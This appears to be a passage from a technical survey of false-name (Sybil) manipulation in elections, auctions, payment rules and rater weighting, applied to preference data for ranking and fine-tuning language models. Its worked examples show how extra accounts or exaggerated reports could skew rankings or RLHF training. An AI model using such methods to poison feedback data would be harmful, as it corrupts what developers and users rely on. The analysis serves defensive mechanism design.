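When no affordable charge removes the incentive to use false names, an operator may have to accept some manipulation. Waggoner, Xia and Conitzer (2012), in *Evaluating Resistance to False-Name Manipulations in Elections*, consider operators who can limit false names, for example with CAPTCHAs, but cannot eliminate them. These operators want the correct outcome to be highly probable, and they want a statistical method for judging whether they got it. This aim is weaker than false-name-proofness, but it does not require a coin toss whenever somebody has a large stake.

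### Checking only some of the accounts

Proof of identity works regardless of the stakes if each person can supply it for only one account. Asking everyone for it is expensive and removes the benefits of anonymity. In *Limited Verification of Identities to Induce False-Name-Proofness*, Conitzer (2007) proposed that the operator collect the votes first and then check only some of the accounts.

According to Conitzer and Yokoo, a set of two or more accounts requires verification if one person could own all of them and would then be strictly better off than with a single account. The operator must ask for proof from at least two accounts in every such set. If the operator asked only one, its owner could answer for that account and keep the benefit of the others. When two requests arrive, the owner can answer only one, because sending the same document twice would reveal that both accounts belong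 to the same person. The operator then deletes every account that failed to respond and starts again with the remaining votes.

Suppose A beats B by 60 votes to 40 under majority rule. If one person owned 20 of A's accounts, the extra 19 made no difference, because A would still have won 41 to 40 had that person voted once. If the person owned 21, the extra accounts turned a tie into a win. Every set of 21 or more accounts for A therefore requires verification. The operator sends requests to 41 of A's 60 accounts, which leaves out 19, so any set of 21 includes at least two that receive a request. With only 40 requests, someone with 21 accounts might have to answer just once, because 20 accounts would receive no request.

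Now suppose that 30 of A's votes come from one person and the other 30 from honest voters. B should win by 40 to 31. Say 22 of the 41 accounts that receive a request belong to the manipulator, who answers for one and loses the other 21. This leaves 39 votes for A, and B leads by one. The operator has to start again because any two of B's accounts could now have changed the result if they had the same owner. The operator sends requests to all 40 of B's voters, all of them respond, and B wins even though the manipulator still has nine accounts.

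Conitzer and Yokoo report that asking at least two accounts in every such set is necessary and sufficient to remove the incentive for false names. For majority rule, the operator can do this by checking one more account than the losing option has votes, so a 90 to 10 result requires 11 checks and a 51 to 49 result requires 50. If the protocol works, nobody opens extra accounts and the operator never has to start again. The checks must still take place, because the incentive would return without them.

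The protocol cannot stop a manipulator from using other people's documents. Conitzer and Yokoo treat this as collusion if those people agree and as identity theft if they do not. Someone who buys accounts from ten people can still pass ten checks if each seller also supplies a document.

### Contested comparisons and raters who do not respond

In practice, honest people also ignore requests for identification. They may have lost interest, changed their email address or decided not to send a passport scan just to rate something. The operator cannot distinguish them from the owners of extra accounts, so any exception made for them would also apply to manipulators.

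A developer has 1,000 comparisons of the same two responses, each from a different account, and wants to label one response as better. All the raters are honest, and 540 prefer A while 460 prefer B. The developer asks 461 of A's raters for identification. If 10% do not respond, A loses 46 votes and leads by only 494 to 460. The developer has now confirmed 415 of the 461 raters it needs for A, so it asks another 46. Five of these do not respond, so it asks five more. If all five respond, the check is complete and A wins by 489 to 460, after 512 requests and the loss of 51 honest comparisons.

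This worked because A's lead was large enough to absorb the losses. The protocol guarantees that the winner has more accounts that respond than the loser. If 80% of A's raters would respond but 95% of B's would, A has 432 responding accounts and B has 437, so B wins even though every account was genuine and A had 80 more supporters. People who distrust identity checks may well share other opinions, including about what a chatbot should say. Checking would then bias the data against them even without any manipulation.

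Visitors to a public voting site have almost no reason to respond, unlike workers whose pay depends on it. Ben-Porat studies a related problem, in which a teacher lets students report their own exam scores and can test only a few of them in person. The teacher must never penalise honest students, which is much harder when the tests are noisy. Conitzer's protocol does not protect an honest rater who misses an email.

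Which voters to ask for verification is also less clear when visitors write their own prompts. Nearly every pair of responses then has only one vote, so no set of votes on a single pair requires verification. The sets that matter are spread across the dataset, and finding them means working out how the fitted scores would change without each possible set. There are too many possible sets to check them all.

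Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, developed a shortcut that could help. It estimates how much each comparison contributes to the score gap between two models, removes a small group of the most influential comparisons, and refits the Bradley–Terry model to see whether the order has changed. On a dataset of about 50,000 comparisons, this took less than three minutes on a personal computer. Removing 0.003% of the preferences, or one or two in every 50,000, changed the top model on Chatbot Arena.

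The researchers were testing how stable the rankings are, not looking for false names, but an operator could send identity requests to the accounts behind the comparisons that the method finds. This would not fully satisfy Conitzer's condition, which covers every set of accounts that one person could profitably own, because the method stops at the first group that changes the ranking and can miss such groups. It also sends the requests to the accounts whose failure to respond would most affect the ranking. If removing two comparisons changes the leader, two honest voters could change it by ignoring an email.

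## Auctions and payments for influence over a model

An operator can charge participants for their effect on the result instead of charging a fixed fee per account. The standard way to do this is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) payment, under which each participant pays an amount equal to the loss that their presence imposes on everyone else. These payments go from participants to the operator, unlike the wages a platform pays its raters.

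When a single item is for sale and the bids are $100, $80 and $50, the highest bidder wins and pays $80, because without that bidder the item would have gone to someone who values it at $80. Bidders have no reason to lie, because their own bid decides whether they win but not what they pay. A second account doesn't help either, since an extra bid can only raise its owner's price.

In a combinatorial auction, which sells several items at once, bidders can name a price for any combination of items. The operator chooses the allocation with the highest total stated value and charges each bidder

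payment = (best total value for the others if this bidder had stayed away) − (total value for the others in the chosen allocation).

If everyone has one account, VCG is strategy-proof and always produces the allocation with the highest total value, which is called efficient.

### Two items, two names

Conitzer and Yokoo show how this fails with two items, A and B. One bidder offers $100 for the pair and nothing for either item alone. A rival values the pair at $80 and also has no use for a single item. The rival loses if it bids honestly.

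Now the rival enters under two names, one bidding $80 for A and the other $80 for B. Both win because their bids total $160, which exceeds the $100 bid for the pair. Without the first name, the pair would go to the $100 bidder. With it, the other participants get a total value of $80, based on the second name's bid. The first name therefore pays $100 − $80 = $20, and so does the second. The rival gets a pair worth $80 to them for $40, and the bidder who valued it at $100 gets nothing.

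Bidders who would have won anyway can also use false names to save money. *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2002) describes a bidder who values each of two items at 7 and faces a rival offering 12 for the pair. Under one name, the bidder pays 12. If the bidder instead bids for each item under a different name, each name pays 12 − 7 = 5, for a total of 10.

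A bidder can also gain by using a false name and then abandoning it without paying. In another of Conitzer and Yokoo's examples, one bidder offers $100 for items A and B together, another offers $40 for A, and a third wants only B, which it values at $20. The third bidder loses if it bids honestly. If it instead bids $100 for A under one name and $60 for B under another, both names win, at prices of $40 and $0. The bidder then abandons the first name without paying the $40 and keeps B for free. The usual definition of false-name-proofness does not cover this tactic, although most of the known false-name-proof auctions resist it.

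### Why no other payment rule works

Yokoo and colleagues proved that no combinatorial auction can be both efficient and false-name-proof if honest bidders must never pay more than their winnings are worth to them. The result is usually dated to 2004, when the paper appeared in a journal. The proof below uses the amounts from the first example.

1. One person offers $80 for A, another offers $80 for B, and a third offers $100 for the pair. An efficient auction sells to the first two. The first would still have won with a bid of $21, and a bidder whose true value was $21 could not be charged more than that. The price for A can therefore be at most about $20, or the $80 bidder would pretend to value it at $21. The same is true of B.
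2. Now a single person values A and B at $80 each and the pair at $160, and faces the same $100 bidder. Efficiency gives this person both items. Two names would get them for about $40, so a false-name-proof auction cannot charge more than that for one honest bid.
3. Finally, replace this person with one who values each item at $45 and the pair at $90. Efficiency now requires the $100 bidder to win. But by claiming to value the items at $80 each, the newcomer would get a pair worth $90 for about $40, so the auction is not strategy-proof.

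VCG is safe in some important cases. Let U(S) be the most value that a group of bidders could get from a set of items S. Yokoo and colleagues show that VCG is false-name-proof if, for every group and any two sets S and T,

U(S) + U(T) ≥ U(S ∪ T) + U(S ∩ T).

This condition, called submodularity, means that an extra item adds less value when there are already more items to share out. It fails for the $100 bidder, who gets nothing from A or B alone but $100 from both. It holds when buyers treat the items as substitutes, such as when the items are identical and each additional one is worth no more to a buyer than the last. The combined valuation of the other bidders must be submodular, not just each bidder's own valuation, as *Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities* points out. *False-name-proofness with Bid Withdrawal* (2012) shows that submodularity is also necessary if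 bidders can abandon false names, provided that bidders may value a set of items at the sum of the items' individual values.

### The price of safety

The simplest false-name-proof auction is the Set mechanism, which sells all the items as one bundle to the highest bidder at the second-highest bid. Because only one bidder wins, bidding under extra names cannot lower the winner's price and may raise it. However, the items may be worth far more divided among several bidders than sold to one.

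The Minimal Bundle mechanism tries to reduce this waste. In its simplest form, each bidder wants one particular bundle. The operator goes through the bids from highest to lowest and accepts each one that does not overlap with a bundle already sold. The price of a bundle is the highest bid from anyone else for a bundle that overlaps with it. Conitzer and Yokoo give an example with four items:

| Bidder | Bundle | Bid | Result |
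|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B | $100 | wins, pays $70 |
| 2 | C and D | $80 | wins, pays $70 |
| 3 | B and D | $70 | loses |
| 4 | C | $60 | loses |
| 5 | A | $50 | loses |

If bidder 1 bought A and B under separate names, A would cost $50 because of bidder 5, and B would cost $70 because of bidder 3. The total of $120 is more than the $70 bidder 1 would pay by bidding honestly. The winners get $180 of value from the items, whereas the Set mechanism would sell everything to bidder 1, who values it all at $100.

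Iwasaki, Conitzer and colleagues (2010), in *Worst-case efficiency ratio in false-name-proof combinatorial auction mechanisms*, proved that no false-name-proof auction of m items can guarantee more than 2/(m + 1) of the best possible value. The result covers only auctions that don't use chance and that satisfy some mild conditions, such as treating all items alike.

The worst case with two items arises when one person offers $100 for the pair, another offers $99 for A, and a third offers $49 for B. Selling the items separately would create $148 of value, but a false-name-proof auction has to give the pair to the $100 bidder. If the $49 bid won, someone who instead offered $99 for B would also win, and would pay at most $49. Since the auction treats the items alike, the $99 bidder for A would then pay at most $49 too. A person who wants only A could therefore make both $99 bids under two names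 and get A, plus an unwanted B, for at most $98. With one honest bid, that person would lose to the $100 bidder, so they would gain by using false names.

For m items, the limit is 2/(m + 1), or 18% with ten items. The Set mechanism guarantees 1/m, or 10% with ten items. The Minimal Bundle mechanism guarantees the same when each bidder wants a single bundle, but guarantees nothing in general. Iwasaki and colleagues designed an auction that reaches the limit when each bidder wants a single bundle.

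### Keeping VCG anyway

Preventing false-name bidding may not be worth the value an operator gives up, since the manipulation may do little harm. Alkalay-Houlihan and Vetta (2014), in *False-Name Bidding and Economic Efficiency in Combinatorial Auctions*, argue that honest bidding is only a means to a good allocation. They measure how strongly items complement one another by a number α, where an item adds at most α times as much value to a larger collection as to a smaller one within it. In their example, a company values either of two broadband licences at $1 billion alone and both together at $8 billion. The first licence adds $1 billion and the second adds $7 billion, so α is 7.

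They prove that VCG achieves at least 1/(1 + α) of the best possible value in any Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of bids from which no bidder gains by deviating alone. The proof allows everyone to use false names, but assumes that no one makes bids that risk a loss and that the false bids respect the same limit on complementarity. The guarantee is one half when α is 1 and one eighth when α is 7, regardless of the number of items. A guarantee of one eighth is better than the Set mechanism's only when there are more than eight items.

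This is a good argument for VCG when complementarities are weak. It does not cover the $80 and $100 bidders, for whom a second item is worth infinitely more than the first. The guarantee also assumes that bidders reach an equilibrium. It concerns only total value, so a manipulator can still take items from somebody else at a low price.

Uncertainty is another defence, because the $80 bidder needs to know a lot about rival bids to profit from false names. Suppose that instead of the $100 bidder, the rivals are two people who each want one item and bid $60 for it. The two $80 bids still win, but each name pays $60, so the bidder spends $120 on a pair worth $80. An honest bid would have lost and cost nothing. Any split that profits against the $100 bidder loses at least $40 against the two $60 bidders, and the most it could gain is $80. False names are therefore not worthwhile if the bidder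 thinks there is less than a one-in-three chance of facing the $100 bidder rather than the two $60 bidders.

Gafni, Lavi and Tennenholtz (2019) introduced a formal analysis of such cases in *VCG Under False-name Attacks*. They ask when honest bidding under one name is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, meaning it is each bidder's best choice on average, given their beliefs about the others and provided the others are honest too. This condition is weaker than false-name-proofness, and an operator who relies on it needs to know roughly what bidders believe.

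### Choosing one model for everyone

An auction divides items among bidders, but everyone shares the model that a developer trains. This makes false names more powerful, because someone who bids for the same item under two names competes with themselves and drives up the price, while two bids for the same model reinforce each other.

Suppose a developer uses VCG payments to decide whether to release model A or model B. Ten people each value B at 10 more than A, for a total of 100, and an eleventh values A at 10 more than B. If the eleventh person claims a value of 101, A wins by 101 to 100, but that person must pay 100, the value the others lose by not getting B. They gain only 10 from A, so lying leaves them 90 worse off.

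If the person uses two accounts that each claim 101, A wins by 202 to 100. To calculate the first account's payment, the operator removes it and finds that A would still win by 101 to 100. The account did not change the outcome, so it pays nothing, and the same is true of the second. The person gets A for free, and the ten others lose a total of 100.

A limit on what each account may claim doesn't prevent this. If the limit is 10, B's supporters can still claim their full 100, but the person can open 12 accounts that each claim 10 for A. A then wins by 120 to 100. It would still win by 110 to 100 if any one of those accounts were removed, so again nobody pays. The operator can't simply charge these accounts more, because 12 real people who each value A at 10 more than B would look the same, and A would then be the right choice.

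Lesca, Todo and Yokoo (2014), in *Coexistence of Utilitarian Efficiency and False-name-proofness in Social Choice*, show that the problem extends beyond VCG. If the same range of preferences is possible for every participant, and at least two options could each be somebody's clear favourite, no payments can make an efficient rule satisfy both false-name-proofness and participation. The exception for substitutes in auctions does not apply here.

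They then drop the participation requirement and find two rules that work. The first charges each account the total value that all other accounts lose by not getting their favourite option. In the example, each of the two false accounts would pay 100 for the losses of B's supporters, or 200 in total for a model worth 10 to their owner. But each of B's supporters would also pay 90, even though they lost the vote. The second rule adds a surcharge to the VCG payment, equal to the largest difference between best and worst option that any other account reports. The false accounts would then pay 101 each. Under this second rule, an honest participant never loses more, compared with staying away, than the largest difference that anyone reports, whereas under the first rule the loss can grow with the number of participants.

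Lesca and colleagues have in mind communities whose members can't opt out, such as the developers of an open-source project. But most visitors to a rating site would leave if they could be charged for voting.

### Paying for influence over fine-tuning

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, apply VCG payments to training itself. They imagine several groups, such as hospitals in one city or departments of one company, that share the cost of fine-tuning a language model. Each group reports a reward model expressing its preferences and the number of its members, w. The provider then trains the language model to maximise

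Σ wᵢvᵢ − penalty,

where vᵢ is the average score that the model's responses receive from group i's reward model, and the penalty grows as the model moves away from its starting point. Each group pays the loss that it causes the others, with the penalty included in the calculation.

Without payments, groups usually gain by exaggerating, for example by giving a very low score to a response they only mildly dislike. The researchers tested this on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. In one experiment, one group wanted harmless answers and the other wanted funny ones. In another, one group wanted faithful summaries and the other cared about their general quality. A group got a model it liked better by overstating its size or its disagreement with the other group. But its VCG payment rose by more than the improvement was worth to it, so reporting honestly was the best strategy in every case they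 report.

Their proof covers a group that lies about its size, but their main text does not consider a group that registers twice. A small example shows that the difference is large. Suppose a model can give two responses, which are equally likely before training. A group of 20 gives the first a score of 1 and the second 0, while a group of 10 has the opposite scores. The training penalty is 10 times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved. Training then raises the first response's probability to 73%, and the larger group pays 4.62.

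If the 20 members register as two groups of ten, the trained model is the same, but their total payment falls to 2.22. With 20 groups of one, it falls to 0.20. The VCG formula treats each small group's allies as "others", so the group's benefit to them offsets its harm to opponents. The members get this discount even if they report their preferences and numbers truthfully.

Inventing members is also cheap. If the original group of 20 stays together and adds a fictitious one-member group, the first response's probability rises to 75%, which is worth 0.38 to the real members. The fictitious group pays 0.01, and its presence lowers the real group's payment from 4.62 to 4.54.

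Changing the payment rule helps little. Sun and colleagues prove that with this penalty and some other common ones, any payment that makes honest reporting optimal can differ from theirs only by an amount that doesn't depend on the payer's own report. Lesca and colleagues' surcharges have this form, and they make people prefer not to take part. Extra groups also add work for the provider, because calculating the payments exactly requires retraining the model without each group in turn. Sun and colleagues suggest approximating the retrained models with ones saved during the main training run or with shorter runs.

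### Bidding for words

Other proposals sell influence over a trained model's output without changing the model. In *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models*, Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues (2023) consider advertisers who each have their own language model. Their example is a joint advertisement for a Hawaiian resort and an airline that flies there. The text is generated one token (a word or part of one) at a time. For each token, every advertiser's model supplies that advertiser's preferred probabilities, and the auction averages them, weighted by the advertisers' bids.

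To set the price, the operator fixes the random number that selects the token and finds the lowest bid the advertiser could have made without changing the selection. The advertiser pays that amount, which is zero if the same token would have appeared without any bid. On average, advertisers pay more when their bids bring the token probabilities closer to what they want.

Dütting and colleagues analyze whether an advertiser gains by changing its bid, but not whether it gains by entering twice. Their averaging rule also rewards splitting a bid across several names. Suppose two advertisers bid $1 each and want completely different tokens. Each gets its preferred token half the time and pays 19.3 cents per token on average. If one of them enters twice with the same model and bids 50 cents under each name, the averaged probabilities don't change, but its total payment falls to 7.5 cents per token.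 With ten names bidding 10 cents each, it pays 1.3 cents.

Later designs vary what participants report and when they bid. In *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising* (2024), advertisers report how much they value possible replies, and in *Data-Driven Mechanism Design* (2024), participants pay to move the output away from what a platform's own model would produce. *Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising* (2026) holds a separate auction for each segment of a reply. *Token-Level Advertising* (2026) lets several advertisers influence the tokens but selects a single winner at the end, and *Diffusion-Based Auctions for Multi-Winner Banner Ads* (2026) applies auctions to generated images. Where these designs guarantee truthfulness, an advertiser cannot gain by changing its report. Whether it could gain by bidding under two names needs a separate analysis,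 since ordinary VCG has the same guarantee but can still be manipulated with false names.

Conitzer's partial identity checks can fix some of these failures. In the auction with the $80 and $100 bidders, the operator asks both winning names for identification. Their owner can provide it for only one, so the operator deletes the other and the $100 bidder wins. In the fine-tuning example, however, any two groups on the same side would pay less than they would as one, so the operator has to check every group that shares a side with another. A provider that has contracts with eight hospitals can do this. But an identity check does not determine whether a hospital with 20 real departments should count as one participant or as 20. In the example, the hospital pays 4.62 if it counts as one and 0.20 if it counts as 20.

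## How weighting each rater rewards extra accounts

Most platforms don't charge raters for influence, but they still have to decide how much weight to give each account, because some raters submit three comparisons and others submit three thousand. A developer may want to stop the busiest raters from dominating, or to give more weight to groups with few members in the data. The weighting rule it chooses also determines how much influence a rater gains by opening a second account.

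### The splitting test

Let w(n) be the total weight of an account that has submitted n comparisons. A rater can submit n comparisons through one account, for a weight of w(n), or divide them equally among k accounts, for a total of k · w(n/k). A weighting rule is split-proof if dividing the same comparisons among several accounts never raises their total weight.

| Rule | w(n) | Total for k accounts | Gain from splitting |
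|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight per account | 1 | k | k times |
| Square root of volume | √n | √k · √n | √k times |
| Cap at c | the smaller of n and c | the smaller of n and kc | none up to c; above c, the smaller of k and n/c |
| Proportional to volume | n | n | none |

Suppose a rater divides 400 comparisons among four accounts. Under equal weight, the rater's total rises from 1 to 4. Under square-root weight it rises from 20 to 40, and with a cap of 100 it rises from 100 to 400. Under proportional weight it is 400 either way. (The rater's share of all the weight grows a little less than these figures suggest, because the new accounts also enlarge the total.)

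A cap gives only the raters who exceed it a reason to split their comparisons across accounts, whereas equal weight gives everyone with at least two comparisons a reason to do so. Ordinary reward-model training weights raters in proportion to how many comparisons they make, because the loss has one term for every comparison. If a developer leaves these weights unchanged, raters therefore gain no weight by splitting. Dividing each term by the number of comparisons from the same account gives every account equal weight, so raters can gain weight by splitting.

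### Why only proportional weight passes

People can also merge accounts, for example when two workers share one login. If a rule rewards neither splitting nor merging, we can derive its form in three steps.

1. Splitting must not pay, so w(a) + w(b) ≤ w(a + b) for any volumes a and b.
2. Merging must not pay, so w(a + b) ≤ w(a) + w(b).
3. The two sides are therefore equal. Adding one comparison at a time gives w(2) = 2w(1), w(3) = 3w(1) and, in general, w(n) = n · w(1).

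If the operator measures work in fractional hours, the argument also requires the rule to be monotone, meaning that more work never reduces the weight. The same steps then determine the weight for every rational number of hours, and monotonicity determines the weights for the irrational numbers in between.

A proportional rule can't cap anyone's influence, because n · w(1) eventually exceeds any cap as n grows. Allowing the rule to reward merging doesn't help, because step 1 alone implies that if m comparisons carry any weight, ten times as many must carry at least ten times the weight. If an operator caps the weight of each account, some raters will therefore gain by opening another.

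Chen, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden (2019), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Block Rewards*, prove a more general version for Bitcoin. Computers called miners compete for a reward by guessing solutions to a puzzle, and each miner's expected share is proportional to its computing power. The researchers asked what other divisions were possible, and let a miner's share depend in any way on everyone else's power. They set four conditions:

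- Symmetry: shares depend on power and not on names.
- Strong budget balance: the shares add up to the whole reward.
- Sybil-proofness: no miner gains by dividing its power among several names.
- Weak collusion-proofness: if miners merge and share the proceeds in proportion to their power, at least one of them does not gain.

Only the proportional rule meets all four. The proof begins with miners of equal power. If five miners have one unit each, symmetry gives each of them a fifth. Suppose instead that one miner has three units and two others have one each. If the large miner got more than three fifths, three of the five single-unit miners could merge and all be better off. If it got less, it would gain by splitting into three. So it must get exactly three fifths, and the other two share the rest equally. Repeating this argument with more large miners covers every case.

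Raters' shares of influence over a weighted average also sum to one, so the theorem covers any rule that sets those shares by volume alone. Chen and colleagues show that making shares proportional to the square root of power rewards participants for splitting into several identities, while making them proportional to the square of power rewards participants for merging into one.

They also consider rules that withhold part of the reward. Under a slightly stronger condition on collusion, the only such rules allowed are those that multiply every proportional share by the same factor, which must not fall as total power grows. An operator could apply such a rule to comparisons by adding 1,000 invented ones, split evenly between the two options. These would pull the score gap towards zero when data are scarce but hardly affect it when data are plentiful. Raters would still gain nothing by splitting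 into several accounts.

Economists reached a similar result much earlier while studying how to divide a bankrupt estate among creditors. *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* (Zumer, Segal-Halevi and Sarne, 2026) recounts O'Neill's 1982 proof that, given a few other conditions, the proportional rule is the only one under which merging or splitting claims makes no difference. A cap in this setting pays each creditor the smaller of their claim and a common amount. If an estate of 2 is divided between claims of 2 and 1, both creditors get 1. If the larger creditor splits their claim into two claims of 1, each of the three claims gets 2/3, so that creditor collects 4/3.

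Another bankruptcy rule deters splitting by subtracting the same loss from every claim, down to a minimum of zero. An operator can similarly ignore each account's first 20 comparisons. Every extra account then wastes 20 comparisons, but this rule favours the most active raters even more than proportional weight does.

### One hundred honest accounts

Suppose 100 honest raters have one account each, and each compares models A and B on 50 prompts. Sixty raters always choose A and 40 always choose B, so A leads 3,000 choices to 2,000. The table shows how many comparisons an attacker must submit for B to at least tie with A.

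| Rule | From one account | From 20 accounts | From any number of accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Square root | 20,000 | 1,000 | 142 |
| Cap of 10 | impossible | 200 | 200 |
| Equal weight | impossible | 20 | 20 |

Under proportional weight, the attacker has to make up a deficit of 1,000 comparisons, however many accounts they use. Under equal weight, the deficit is 20 accounts, which 20 new accounts can make up with one comparison each. Under square-root weight, each honest account has a weight of √50, or about 7.07, so A leads by about 141. A single account would need 20,000 comparisons to make up that deficit, but 142 accounts can do it with one each.

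Equal weight is still the better defence if accounts are hard enough to get. Suppose getting an account takes as much effort as x comparisons. The attack then takes as much effort as 20 + 20x comparisons under equal weight and 1,000 + x under proportional weight, so equal weight is harder to attack once x exceeds about 52, which is close to the 50 comparisons that each honest rater submits. An account that requires only an email address takes much less effort to get than 50 careful comparisons, though one that requires a verified passport may well take more.

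However, the attacker's comparisons don't need to be careful, and software can submit them for almost nothing. Proportional weight then gives little protection unless the operator also limits how fast an account can vote. With a limit of 20 comparisons a day, submitting 1,000 comparisons takes 50 days with one account, or one day with 50 accounts. Because this cap resets every day, it also gives an impatient attacker a reason to split the work across accounts.

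### The case for counting raters equally

Proportional weight has a drawback even when nobody uses false names. In the example, one honest rater who submits 1,000 comparisons for B would cancel the lead that the other 100 raters gave A.

Data collection often depends on a few very active people. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016) found that the busiest 20% of workers did about 90% of the work in three large image-labelling datasets. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Anthropic paid about 300 people to provoke bad behaviour from its models, and about 50 of them wrote roughly 80% of the attacks. If developers weighted workers by the number of attacks they wrote, each of those 50 would count, on average, about 20 times as much as each of the others. The busiest voters on Arena also cast a disproportionate share of its votes.

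The same pattern appears among volunteers. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes a public dataset of chatbot conversations from more than 13,500 contributors. A small number of "power users" supplied much of it, and the researchers warn that the dataset therefore probably over-represents the values and interests of the most engaged contributors. Among those who answered a survey, 89% identified as male.

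Limiting the influence of active raters also makes statistical sense, because repeated judgements from one person are weaker evidence than the same number from different people. If any two judgements by the same rater have a correlation of ρ, the most precise average gives an account with n judgements a weight of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ). With ρ = 0.1, that weight is 1 for a single judgement, 5.3 for ten and 8.5 for 50, and it never exceeds 10. But a rater who divides 50 judgements equally among five accounts raises their total weight from 8.5 to 26.3, so the best weights for honest data still give raters a strong reason to split.

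A compromise is to count every account once, but only after it has submitted 50 comparisons. In the example, the attacker then needs 20 accounts and 1,000 comparisons. Like any rule that limits each account's influence, this one rewards splitting, but only raters with at least 100 comparisons can gain. It suits a paid workforce better than a public site such as Arena, where the threshold would exclude most voters.

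### Submitting the same judgement twice

The splitting test assumes that the amount of work stays the same. An extra account can also let its owner resubmit old work, and proportional weight does not prevent this.

*Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (2026) measured both effects in schemes that divide credit among people who supply training data. When one contributor split into three identities, the total payoff rose to 2.40 times its honest level under equal credit per identity and did not change under equal credit per example. When the identities also submitted exact copies of examples, credit per example paid 1.77 times as much. (Equal credit paid less than three times as much because everyone shares a fixed total. Among eight contributors, for instance, splitting into three raises a share from 1/8 to 3/10, which is 2.4 times.)

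Shapley values, a more sophisticated scheme, credit each contributor with the average improvement their data bring, but splitting alone still raised this credit to 1.60 times its honest level. Grouping the identities by their true owner before dividing the credit removed the gain, but the experimenters had to supply the true owners. When they grouped identities by the apparent source of the data instead, splitting still raised the credit to 1.61 times its honest level.

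An operator can't just delete matching labels. Independent observers can give identical reports, and reports that look different can all come from one observation (*Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, 2026). Honest raters who compare the same pair will often give the same answer because they have only two or three to choose from.

Extra accounts matter most when several raters judge the same item. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) describes majority voting as the standard way to combine such labels for training. With three raters per item, a person who controls two of them can decide the label alone. If raters are assigned at random, someone who holds 20 of 1,000 accounts will control at least two of the three raters on about 0.12% of items, and someone who holds 200 will do so on about 10%.

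A developer can instead keep every label as a separate training example, which *Diverging Preferences* also tests. If all accounts are equally active, the person with 20 accounts then supplies about 2% of the labels. This limits the influence of a large block of accounts, because 60% of the accounts supply only 60% of the labels, whereas under majority voting they would decide about 65% of the outcomes outright.

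When comparisons are pooled, a rater can gain by exaggerating even without extra accounts. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) analyses training that ignores who made each comparison. Such training produces a weighted average of the effects that each rater's reports would have separately. The paper shows that raters generally gain by reporting stronger preferences than they hold, and that they could always gain more by exaggerating further. Dividing a rater's data between two accounts does not change the average, so this weighting prevents manipulation by splitting data but not by exaggeration.

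### Normalised scores and demographic weights

When raters give stars instead of choosing between two responses, some are more generous than others. A common correction is to subtract each account's average rating and divide by its standard deviation. Suppose a rater gives five stars to five answers from model A and one star to five answers from other models. The average is 3 and the standard deviation is 2, so each of A's answers gets +1, for a total of +5.

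If the rater splits these ratings between two accounts in the same mix, the total is still +5. If the split is uneven, with four of A's answers and one other in the first account and the reverse in the second, the total falls to +4. In general, an account that rates a answers from A and b other answers can add at most √(ab) to A's total, and splitting the same ratings among several accounts never raises the sum of these limits. This kind of normalisation is therefore split-proof. But if the operator then averages each account's normalised ratings and weights all accounts equally, the gain from k accounts is again k.

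Normalising the weights themselves also tends to reward extra accounts. *Algorithmic Fragility and Persona Bias in LLM-Generated Autistic Communication* (2026) describes a scheme that weights each annotator by their trust score divided by the team's average score, so the average weight in every team is 1. In a team of four with equal scores, each member has 25% of the team's weight. If one of them joined again under another name with the same score, that person would have 40%, and the team's total weight would rise from 4 to 5. There is no sign that anyone did this in the study, but an open platform using the same formula would give people a reason to.

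Demographic reweighting gives each group a fixed share of the total weight, such as its share of the population, and divides it among the group's accounts. Suppose group X gets 5% of the weight and has ten accounts, while group Y gets 20% and has 200. Each account in X then carries 0.5% of the weight, and each in Y carries 0.1%. Ten false accounts would gain 2.5% of the total weight if they claimed to belong to X, compared with about 1% if they claimed to belong to Y. The false accounts in X would also halve the weight of its real members.

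So reweighting makes false accounts most valuable in the groups it is meant to help. Because the shares are fixed, no number of accounts in X can gain more than 5%, but a person with several accounts can claim a different identity for each. Dividing a group's weight by its number of comparisons instead of its number of accounts removes the gain from splitting within a group, but a rater can still gain by moving some comparisons to an account in a group with less data.

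### A reward model for each rater or group

A developer can train a separate reward model for each rater and average the scores, instead of pooling everyone's comparisons. If all the models use the same scale, each account gets equal weight, so a person with k accounts counts k times. The main obstacle is that each account needs enough comparisons to train a model. A developer can also train one model per group and give each group a fixed share of the weight, which works like demographic reweighting. An extra account then gives its owner more influence within a group, or influence over another one.

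Some methods protect the worst-off rater or group instead of taking an average. MaxMin-RLHF, a method from 2024, trains the language model to maximize the lowest reward among the raters or groups. Suppose the model gives response A with probability x, A's supporters get a reward of x, and B's supporters get 1 − x. Whether the groups have 60 and 40 members or 99 and 1, the lower reward is highest when x is one half, which is the same coin toss that the unanimity rule gives. A group therefore gains nothing by adding members with the same preferences, whether they are extra accounts or real people.

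One dishonest account can still help its owner. If A's supporters like A only mildly and get a reward of 0.5 + 0.5x, the method sets x to one third. If one of them exaggerates their preference by reporting a reward of x, the method raises x to one half. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues prove in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) that MaxMin-RLHF is not strategy-proof. When a developer uses a similar method on groups found by clustering the data, a rater may need several accounts to create a new group, but more accounts add little once that group exists.

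### Medians over raters

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a median to limit the influence of dishonest raters. They assume that each rater's reward is a weighted sum of d known features of a response, such as its length or politeness. Their algorithm has four steps:

1. It fits a Bradley–Terry model to each rater's comparisons, which gives one estimated weight per feature.
2. It works out a range of plausible weights around each estimate, and the range is wider when the rater has supplied less informative data.
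3. For each feature, it takes the median weight across raters. Since the individual weights are uncertain, this produces a range of possible medians.
4. It chooses the model behaviour that does best under the least favourable medians in that range.

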